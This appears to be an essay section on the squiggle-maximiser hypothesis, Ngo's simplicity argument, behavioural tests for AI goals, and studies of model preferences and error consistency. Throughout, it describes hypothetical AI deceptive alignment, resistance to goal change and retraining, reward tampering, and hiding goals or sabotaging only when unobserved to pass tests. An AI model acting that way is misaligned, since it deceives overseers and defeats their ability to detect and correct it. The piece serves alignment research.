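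Dung views the thesis more favourably, based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a high score. Designers can change the scoring rule and train the same kind of system to excel at something else. The behaviour rewarded can be as pointless as making squiggles: some systems trained on video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles endlessly. Dung treats the scoring rule as the system's final goal, at least in a loose sense, and takes such cases as some evidence that skill and goals are independent.

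He acknowledges a gap in this evidence. Pointless scoring rules have produced great skill at particular games, but a superintelligence would need to handle many complicated real-world tasks, and perhaps only some scoring rules can teach a system to do that. If so, becoming generally intelligent would limit the goals a system could have, and the thesis would need a larger exception than any Bostrom lists.

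## Whether training could produce such a goal, and how one would tell

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a squiggle maximiser is likely. Hardly anybody would build one on purpose, so an argument that one is likely has to explain why training would favour such a goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out such an argument in a forum post in July 2024. He was trying to put Yudkowsky's ideas about inner misalignment into his own terms, and he warned that he didn't endorse the result and that Yudkowsky might not either.

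### Ngo's argument from simplicity

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. He takes intelligence to be, roughly, the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat" and a few details instead of the colour of every pixel, and a scientific law can replace a long table of measurements. If intelligent minds work like this, a superintelligence should be under strong pressure to represent things compactly. Ngo doesn't say which part of training would create this pressure, and he thinks the argument doesn't depend on which part it is.

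As his next premise, he expects the simplest goals to be *decomposable*, meaning that the agent can score many small parts of the world separately and add up the scores. A squiggle count works this way, since a squiggle on Mars scores one point whatever is happening on Venus. He also expects the simplest goals to have a wide scope. A goal about the squiggles in one room needs a definition of a room, which would have to deal with open doorways, balconies and walls that somebody later knocks down. A goal about all the squiggles in the region that light could reach from here needs only some physics to define its scope.

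The last premise is that an AI's goals would drift towards the simplest ones. An AI that made squiggles instead of doing its job would get a low score in training, but one that understood it was in training might do its job well to win people's trust and make squiggles later. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. An AI that secretly wanted giant clocks would behave in the same way, so the training score would no longer depend on which of these goals the AI had. Training often includes *regularisation*, which favours simpler models among those that do equally well. This could gradually simplify the AI's goal, making the AI more misaligned without changing its behaviour.

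Ngo compares this drift with a change he described in an earlier post, *Value systematization*, in which people replace a collection of values with a simpler principle that covers most of them, even though this sacrifices some of what they originally valued. Utilitarians, for example, begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Some of them keep a long list of things that make a life go well, while others count only satisfied preferences, or only pleasure. Ngo says that once science can describe pleasure at the level of brain circuits, the extreme hedonists' hope of filling the universe with hedonium will be a kind of squiggle maximisation, where the squiggles are whichever small circuits produce happiness best. On this comparison, the squiggle hypothesis is that AIs will come to resemble extreme hedonists for similar reasons,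 but will maximise a pattern that appeals to nobody else.

The comparison with hedonists gives more support to the claim that an AI's goal could become this simple than to the claim that the goal would be worthless. Hedonists valued pleasure from the beginning, along with other things, and dropped the rest. By analogy, an AI that started with a rough wish to please its users would end up with a simpler version of that wish, perhaps to get as many brief signals of approval as possible. That goal could easily be as bad for us as maximising squiggles, but it would come from the AI's training and wouldn't be arbitrary.

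It is also unclear how many people complete the change. One forum commenter doubts that most self-described hardcore utilitarians have, and suspects that a somewhat confused verbal part of them is fighting with the other parts. Ngo calls it a "somewhat worrying datapoint" that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates with intelligence, but he gives no figures. People who have studied philosophy are also more likely to have come across the view.

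### Whether compression simplifies goals

In a follow-up post, Ngo objects that compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, a chemist could work out all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but doing this for every problem would take far too long. People and language models therefore store huge numbers of facts that they could derive from others, and a superintelligence would save time by doing the same. An intelligent mind needs some compact representations, but it can keep the others as well.

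Ngo therefore replaces compression with what he calls *systematicity*, the degree to which an agent could rederive its detailed knowledge from a few simple principles. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers all her facts about the park's animals, and may have more to remember, but the facts now fit together and she can make better guesses about a species that has just moved in. Ngo finds it plausible that greater intelligence makes minds more systematic, though he admits nobody can justify this rigorously.

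A commenter on the original post made the related point that more intelligent creatures represent things that simpler ones don't represent at all. A mouse has no concept of calculus, for example, so a person's concept of it can't be a compressed version of the mouse's. The same seems to be true of goals, since a dog's look more complicated than a single-celled organism's, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. If the description of each goal gets shorter while the number of goals grows, the total length of the descriptions may well increase.

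Another commenter argued that a shorter description needn't mean a simpler goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to pick an even number from the integers 1 to 10. A basic AI that stores a yes or no for each integer needs ten bits to represent this goal. A more advanced AI that has "even" among a stock of 16 concepts needs only four, but both AIs accept exactly the same numbers. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a very short way to represent human flourishing and still pursue all of it.

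Ngo replied that some goals can't survive a change of concepts. Someone who believes the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep this goal only by imagining a world with different physics and a vast conspiracy to fake photographs from space. They would much more naturally adopt a similar goal that is simple under their new concepts, such as going into space or reaching the poles. He thinks the same happens, less dramatically, to concepts that turn out to be messy. A person who cared about "air" when people took it for a basic substance would have to decide whether to care about a mixture of 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and a little argon, and how far the proportions could vary. They might decide to care about "gas" instead, until that concept also turned out to be messy.

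This is a good reply to the claim that learning doesn't change goals, but it doesn't show that the changes together move the goal towards squiggles. If an AI attached its goal to a higher level of its world model, as jewellers do with diamond, it would have to replace the goal only when the concept failed at that level, as the concept of the edge of the earth did.

Goals might also escape the pressure altogether. Beliefs have to match the world, and they become compact by capturing its patterns, but goals don't have to match the world. Ngo replies that the line between beliefs and goals is blurred, since wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. He also thinks that an agent with many conflicting goals and no tidy way to resolve the conflicts would act incoherently, especially in new situations that its categories don't fit. But an agent could resolve such conflicts without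 giving up any of its goals. If it had sixteen goals and gave each a fixed weight, it could compare any two plans, and a superintelligence could easily remember sixteen weights.

### Whether the simplest goal is a count

The premise about simple goals seems to describe a squiggle maximiser closely, but the part about decomposability over possible futures doesn't make an agent neutral to risk. A commenter with a background in decision theory pointed out that a risk-averse agent also adds up its scores across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of the number of squiggles, it values an even chance of 100 squiggles or none at half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5.

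Decomposability over *space* rules out the square root. If 100 squiggles lie in two regions, 50 in each, the square roots of the two halves add up to about 14.1, but the square root of the whole is 10. So we can infer that each squiggle is worth the same as the last only if the agent adds up value across regions, and not just across possible futures.

An early version of Ngo's post said that the simplest goals would be unlimited in scope, such as having as many squiggles as possible anywhere. Scott Garrabrant told him that utility functions without an upper limit violate conditions of rationality, a problem like the one raised by the St Petersburg lottery. Ngo concluded that such goals have hidden complexity and changed his premise to refer to goals about everything within reach. The change is reasonable, but it shows that the goal that sounds simplest may not be the simplest.

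A more basic difficulty is that a goal's simplicity depends on the system that has it. One commenter thought that because an AI turns digital inputs into digital outputs, a goal about arrangements of matter isn't simple for it. The AI would have to find squiggles in its world model, which a goal about its reward signal doesn't require. Another commenter expected advanced agents to care about computations and mathematical structures, in which case they would fill the universe with computing hardware and have little use for squiggles.

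Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several other goals that training could produce for much the same reason, which is that they are simple. An AI might seek a high reward on its current task, want training to reinforce each of its individual actions, or want people to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. These goals lead directly to behaviour that training favours, whereas a squiggle maximiser first has to work out that doing well in training will lead to more squiggles. If training favours simple routes to a high score, that is some reason to expect one of these goals instead.

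A pressure towards simplicity alone would favour having no goal. A utility function that gives every outcome 0 is simpler than any count, and an agent with that function would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Ngo could reply that such an agent would do badly in training, while an agent with a distant goal would have a motive to do well. But an AI could also do well out of habit, without representing any goal for the distant future, and regularisation would then have no such goal to simplify into a count of squiggles.

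### Whether the drift would run its course

In his follow-up post, Ngo considers what could stop an AI's goals from becoming as simple as possible, even if they tend that way. People will try to prevent it by examining the system's internals, training it on difficult cases and choosing its design carefully. Ngo thinks this could well work, but he doesn't want to rely on it, because those who expect squiggle maximisers usually doubt that such methods will work on a superintelligence.

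He puts more weight on the AI's resistance to having its goal changed. An agent that wants clocks has a reason to prevent any change that would leave it wanting squiggles, and it might accept being a little less intelligent to avoid one. This reason doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable. Ngo notes that this is mainly an argument against squiggle goals, not against misaligned goals in general, because an agent with a bad but complicated goal would protect that goal too.

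The objection is strongest once the agent controls its own development. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters after each batch of examples, even if the change works against the system's current goal. An AI could deceive the people who grade its work and still be unable to stop regularisation from changing its goal. The drift that Ngo describes could therefore happen early and stop once the AI can prevent it. How far the goal drifts would then depend on how quickly the AI gained control of its development.

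Ngo later began to develop a theory in which an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, which suggests another reason why a mind might never settle on one count. Suppose part of an AI wants squiggles, another part wants clocks, and a tonne of metal can make one unit of either. If the two merge their goals into a weighted sum with 51 per cent on squiggles, all the metal becomes squiggles. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care how the metal is divided, and the slightest incentive could lead it to make only squiggles or only clocks. Both parts might prefer a procedure that protects their interests, such as letting one divide the metal and the other choose a pile. A mind built like this wouldn't maximise any single sum. So far the theory is a research plan, with no results about what happens inside trained networks.

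Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict human writing. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes a pretrained model as a simulator that imitates whatever would come next, and argues that it has no tendency to gather power for any purpose of its own. The post predicts that this will change when developers use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, because that rewards them for bringing about results. A squiggle-like goal would most plausibly arise at this later stage.

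Such a goal would have to arise in a system already full of human ideas. One forum commenter thinks a language model is unlikely to become a paperclip maximiser unprompted, because nearly everyone who has written about the goal treats it as silly or bad. The commenter also thinks it wouldn't be hard to get a model to act like a person who maximises their own wealth, because it would have many real examples to imitate.

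The wide scope that Ngo's argument needs is more plausible. An *episode* is a single task in training, and a model might in principle care about nothing beyond it. In *are ais more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, Anders and Alex suggest that a model could start out caring about more than that, because human writing refers to an AI by one name, as though its many copies were a single individual. The model might therefore pursue reward for every copy that shares its parameters. This goal would have a wide scope, but the thing counted would be reward.

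A developer also could not count on getting a squiggle maximiser by rewarding a system for squiggles. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the common belief that a trained model will act to optimise the objective its developers trained it on. It argues that the belief is false in practice, because training data are limited, models can only approximate the ideal solution and the training algorithm may not find the best one. A system that earned a point for each squiggle might end up wanting squiggles, or points, or things that looked like squiggles in the training factory. It might also just have habits that made a lot of squiggles there.

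### Yudkowsky's odds

In a discussion of Ngo's post, somebody asked Yudkowsky how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to mainly value small molecular squiggles, compared with other misaligned goals. He answered "maybe 1:3 against?" and said he had never considered the question before that day. Those odds mean that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, which he said didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction.

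Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25 per cent. Applying his margin to the odds gives a range of about 3 to 77 per cent for one order of magnitude, and about 0.3 to 97 per cent for two, so the estimate rules out very little. It is also conditional on the superintelligence being uncontrolled, and does not include the probability of that.

Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than ours. Training might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution and learning produced them in humans, and the AI might keep many of them after thinking them over, though he considers the second much less likely than the first. Alternatively, some detailed random noise might get into the AI's first attempt to reflect on its goals and become permanent.

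An AI could mainly make squiggles and still have other goals. Consider a superintelligence with sixteen goals, fifteen of which it can satisfy completely with one planet each. The last goal is to have as many squiggles as possible. It would set aside fifteen planets and turn everything else it could reach into squiggles. Its universe would look almost exactly like a squiggle maximiser's, despite its fifteen other goals. Ngo says his argument works equally well for an AI with many goals, because he wants to explain only why some of them would be unlimited in this way. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence that wanted to fill the universe with sixteen things would kill us just as surely as one that wanted to fill it with one.

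This makes the prediction about resources considerably more plausible than the prediction of a pure squiggle maximiser. The former requires only one goal that can never be fully satisfied. But the fifteen planets could matter a great deal if one of the other goals were the survival of humans.

### Choices that would identify a squiggle maximiser

Researchers who suspect that a capable AI is a squiggle maximiser can't determine its goal by inspecting its parameters, but they can use the definition to predict how it would choose between certain options.

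A squiggle maximiser should trade squiggles for other things at a rate that doesn't depend on how many squiggles it has. It values a tonne of steel at the number of extra squiggles it expects to get from the steel. If that number is a million, it will trade up to a million squiggles for the steel, whether it owns two million or a trillion. An agent that also cared about forests might give up a thousand squiggles to save a forest when it had plenty, but refuse when it had few. Researchers could offer an AI the same trade when it has different numbers of squiggles. They would need to check that the steel was equally useful each time, because steel for a hundredth furnace may add fewer squiggles than steel for the first.

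The test is clearest at the very end, when the AI has no other way to make squiggles. A squiggle maximiser would then burn a library for one more squiggle. An AI that kept the library, even though keeping it couldn't lead to more squiggles, would have some other terminal goal. A similar trade would also identify the AI with sixteen goals, because it would refuse to give up its last fifteen planets for a handful of squiggles.

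A squiggle maximiser should also keep making squiggles after it has met a request. Researchers could ask an AI for 100 squiggles, leave it with spare material and see what it does next. If it leaves the material alone, although using it would be safe and free, that counts strongly against a squiggle maximiser. Carrying on is weaker evidence for one, because Bostrom's agent with a capped goal would also carry on, in case it had miscounted. To tell the two apart, researchers could let the AI spend its remaining time either inspecting the 100 squiggles or making a million more of doubtful quality. An agent whose goal is capped at 100 may well choose the inspection, while a squiggle maximiser would make more unless nearly all of them were likely to fail. Researchers should also check that the AI changes its method when the old one stops producing squiggles, because a faulty system can repeat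 an action endlessly without maximising anything.

Neutrality to risk is easy to measure. Suppose an agent with no squiggles is offered either 100 for certain or an even chance of some larger number and otherwise none. A squiggle maximiser switches to the gamble when the prize passes 200. An agent whose utility is the square root of N switches at 400, and one whose utility is log10(1 + N) switches at 10,200. A switching point well away from 200 would be evidence that the agent is not a squiggle maximiser. The test can distinguish these agents only if the stakes are large compared with what the agent already has. An agent with 10^27 squiggles and a square-root utility would also switch at almost exactly 200, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

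Many other agents are neutral to risk, including one that wants as much money as possible, so researchers also need to find out *what* the AI counts. Clips with the right shape usually hold paper, but researchers can offer the AI a choice where they don't. It could make 1,000 clips of an unfamiliar shape that hold paper well, or 1,001 clips of the classic shape from glass so brittle that they break on first use. If the AI's test covers only the classic shape, it will choose the glass clips. Choosing the useful clips would contradict that prediction, though the AI could still be using a different structural test.

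But the test the AI has learned may not be the one the researchers have in mind. The test might require steel, for instance, and the AI would then reject the glass clips but still be a squiggle maximiser. Researchers would have to vary the material, size, shape and use of the objects separately, guess the AI's test from some of its choices, and see whether the guess predicted the rest. If they had to add a new exception after every trial, that would suggest the AI had no fixed structural test.

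Finally, a squiggle maximiser should prefer real squiggles to reports of them. Given a choice between 10 squiggles with a counter that reads a million and 11 squiggles with a counter that reads zero, it should take the 11. Researchers could offer an AI this choice. If it takes the high reading while understanding that the reading is false, it cares about the counter or about some reward that depends on it. A preference for the high reading seems quite likely in practice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper, reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes often learned to exploit them, for example by raising a proxy measure or tampering with the reward.

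The main difficulty with all these tests is that a capable squiggle maximiser would have reason to hide its goal. Suppose that burning the library would gain it 1,000 squiggles, but that if the offer is a test, its makers will shut it down for accepting, and it will lose a million squiggles it would otherwise have made. Burning the library is worthwhile only if the AI thinks the chance that it is being tested is below 1 in 1,000. If it thinks the chance is higher, it will leave the library alone and look like an agent that values books.

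So if the AI leaves the library alone, that is weak evidence that it isn't a squiggle maximiser, unless the researchers have good reason to believe it didn't suspect a test. They can strengthen the evidence by increasing the number of squiggles the AI would gain from burning the library. If the gain were 900,000 squiggles, a squiggle maximiser should burn it unless it thought a test was at least 90 per cent likely. If the AI does burn the library, that is stronger evidence that it is a squiggle maximiser, although an AI that wanted approval might do the same if it thought the researchers hoped it would.

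### Goals given in a prompt

You can easily make a language model talk like a paperclip maximiser by writing in the prompt, the text it receives before it replies, that its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The model may then propose melting down cars, refuse to let anyone switch it off and pass several of the tests above, but these responses are very little evidence about its terminal goal.

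The simplest explanation is that the model is following its prompt. If you write "staples" instead, it will pursue staples just as hard, so its behaviour gives us no reason to think it has either goal apart from the prompt. A squiggle maximiser's goal wouldn't depend on what anyone told it. It might pretend to switch to staples, but it would still look for ways to get squiggles.

*Power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes a model that is still mostly a simulator. Such a model would continue a text about a ruthless paperclip maker as such texts usually continue. Because the story is so well known, a prompt that mentions paperclips may produce more dramatic behaviour than one about, say, doorknobs. If researchers compared the two and found a large difference, that would mean the model was drawing on the story and not reasoning from the goal.

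An AI with access to real machines can still do damage by pursuing a prompted goal without restraint, whatever its terminal goal is, if it has one. This is the danger in the version of the paperclip story in which someone asks for the paperclips. But such behaviour is not evidence that training has left the AI with a worthless goal of its own.

A model that refuses to play a paperclip maximiser might still have a terminal goal that its developers don't know about. To find one, researchers would have to look for a preference that persists across prompts unrelated to it. For example, a model might keep favouring one odd structure when it designs a bridge, translates a contract and plans a holiday, even though this makes all three results slightly worse. Another sign would be resistance to retraining, because an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would lose nearly everything it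 cares about if developers trained that interest away. A model that was merely following its prompt should have no objection.

### Experiments on consistent preferences and consistent errors

Before asking whether a model counts squiggles, researchers can ask whether it has consistent preferences at all. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and asked each model to reply with a single letter for the state it would prefer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

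They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent such preferences. If a model chose by tossing a coin, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent, and larger models were also more decisive.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

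P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Choices fitted this pattern better as models grew larger. The paper concludes that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and reports some disturbing ones, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

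A squiggle maximiser would pass these checks easily, but so would many other systems. A model that always chose the description that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and swapping the options wouldn't change its choice. So a lack of cycles doesn't show what a model values. It also doesn't show whether the model would act on its answers, because these are stated preferences about sentences. Researchers could still use the method to look for a preference about a count, by adding different numbers of squiggles to the descriptions and checking whether the number predicted the choices better than anything else in them. A model with strong and varied opinions about people and politics, and none about the number of any object, wouldn't look much like a squiggle maximiser, though it could be hiding its preferences.

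In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way every time, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently each time. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into *bias*, which is the error of the model's average behaviour, and *variance*, which is how much its attempts differ from that average. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

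For instance, suppose a coding model's work scores 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, and the error is the squared distance from 1. A model that fails all 30 attempts has an average error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that fails 15 has an average error of 0.5, half from bias and half from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the most capable systems. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions about AI safety. In all these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts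 were about as accurate but still much less consistent.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but inconsistency made up a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

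This is some evidence against the last step of Ngo's argument, since models drifting towards one simple goal should presumably become more consistent on long tasks. But these tasks are a poor test of terminal goals. A squiggle maximiser that sat a chemistry exam would try to answer correctly, because good marks would help it gain trust, and any mistakes would come from ignorance. Its goal would show only in tasks where doing the job well meant fewer squiggles.

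The measure can also count a rare, deliberate action as noise. If a model sabotages 3 of 30 attempts on purpose and succeeds at the rest, its error is 0.1, of which only 0.01 is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. An agent that acted on its real goal only when it thought nobody was watching could produce this result. Researchers would have to check whether the three failures had something in common, such as the absence of a camera.

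The two papers' findings on whether larger models are more coherent can both be true. Choosing between two sentences with a single letter is a very short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. A model could rank outcomes consistently but act incoherently when trying to bring one about over several hundred steps. Filling a galaxy with squiggles would take far more steps, so a squiggle maximiser would need both stable preferences and the ability to act on them for a very long time.
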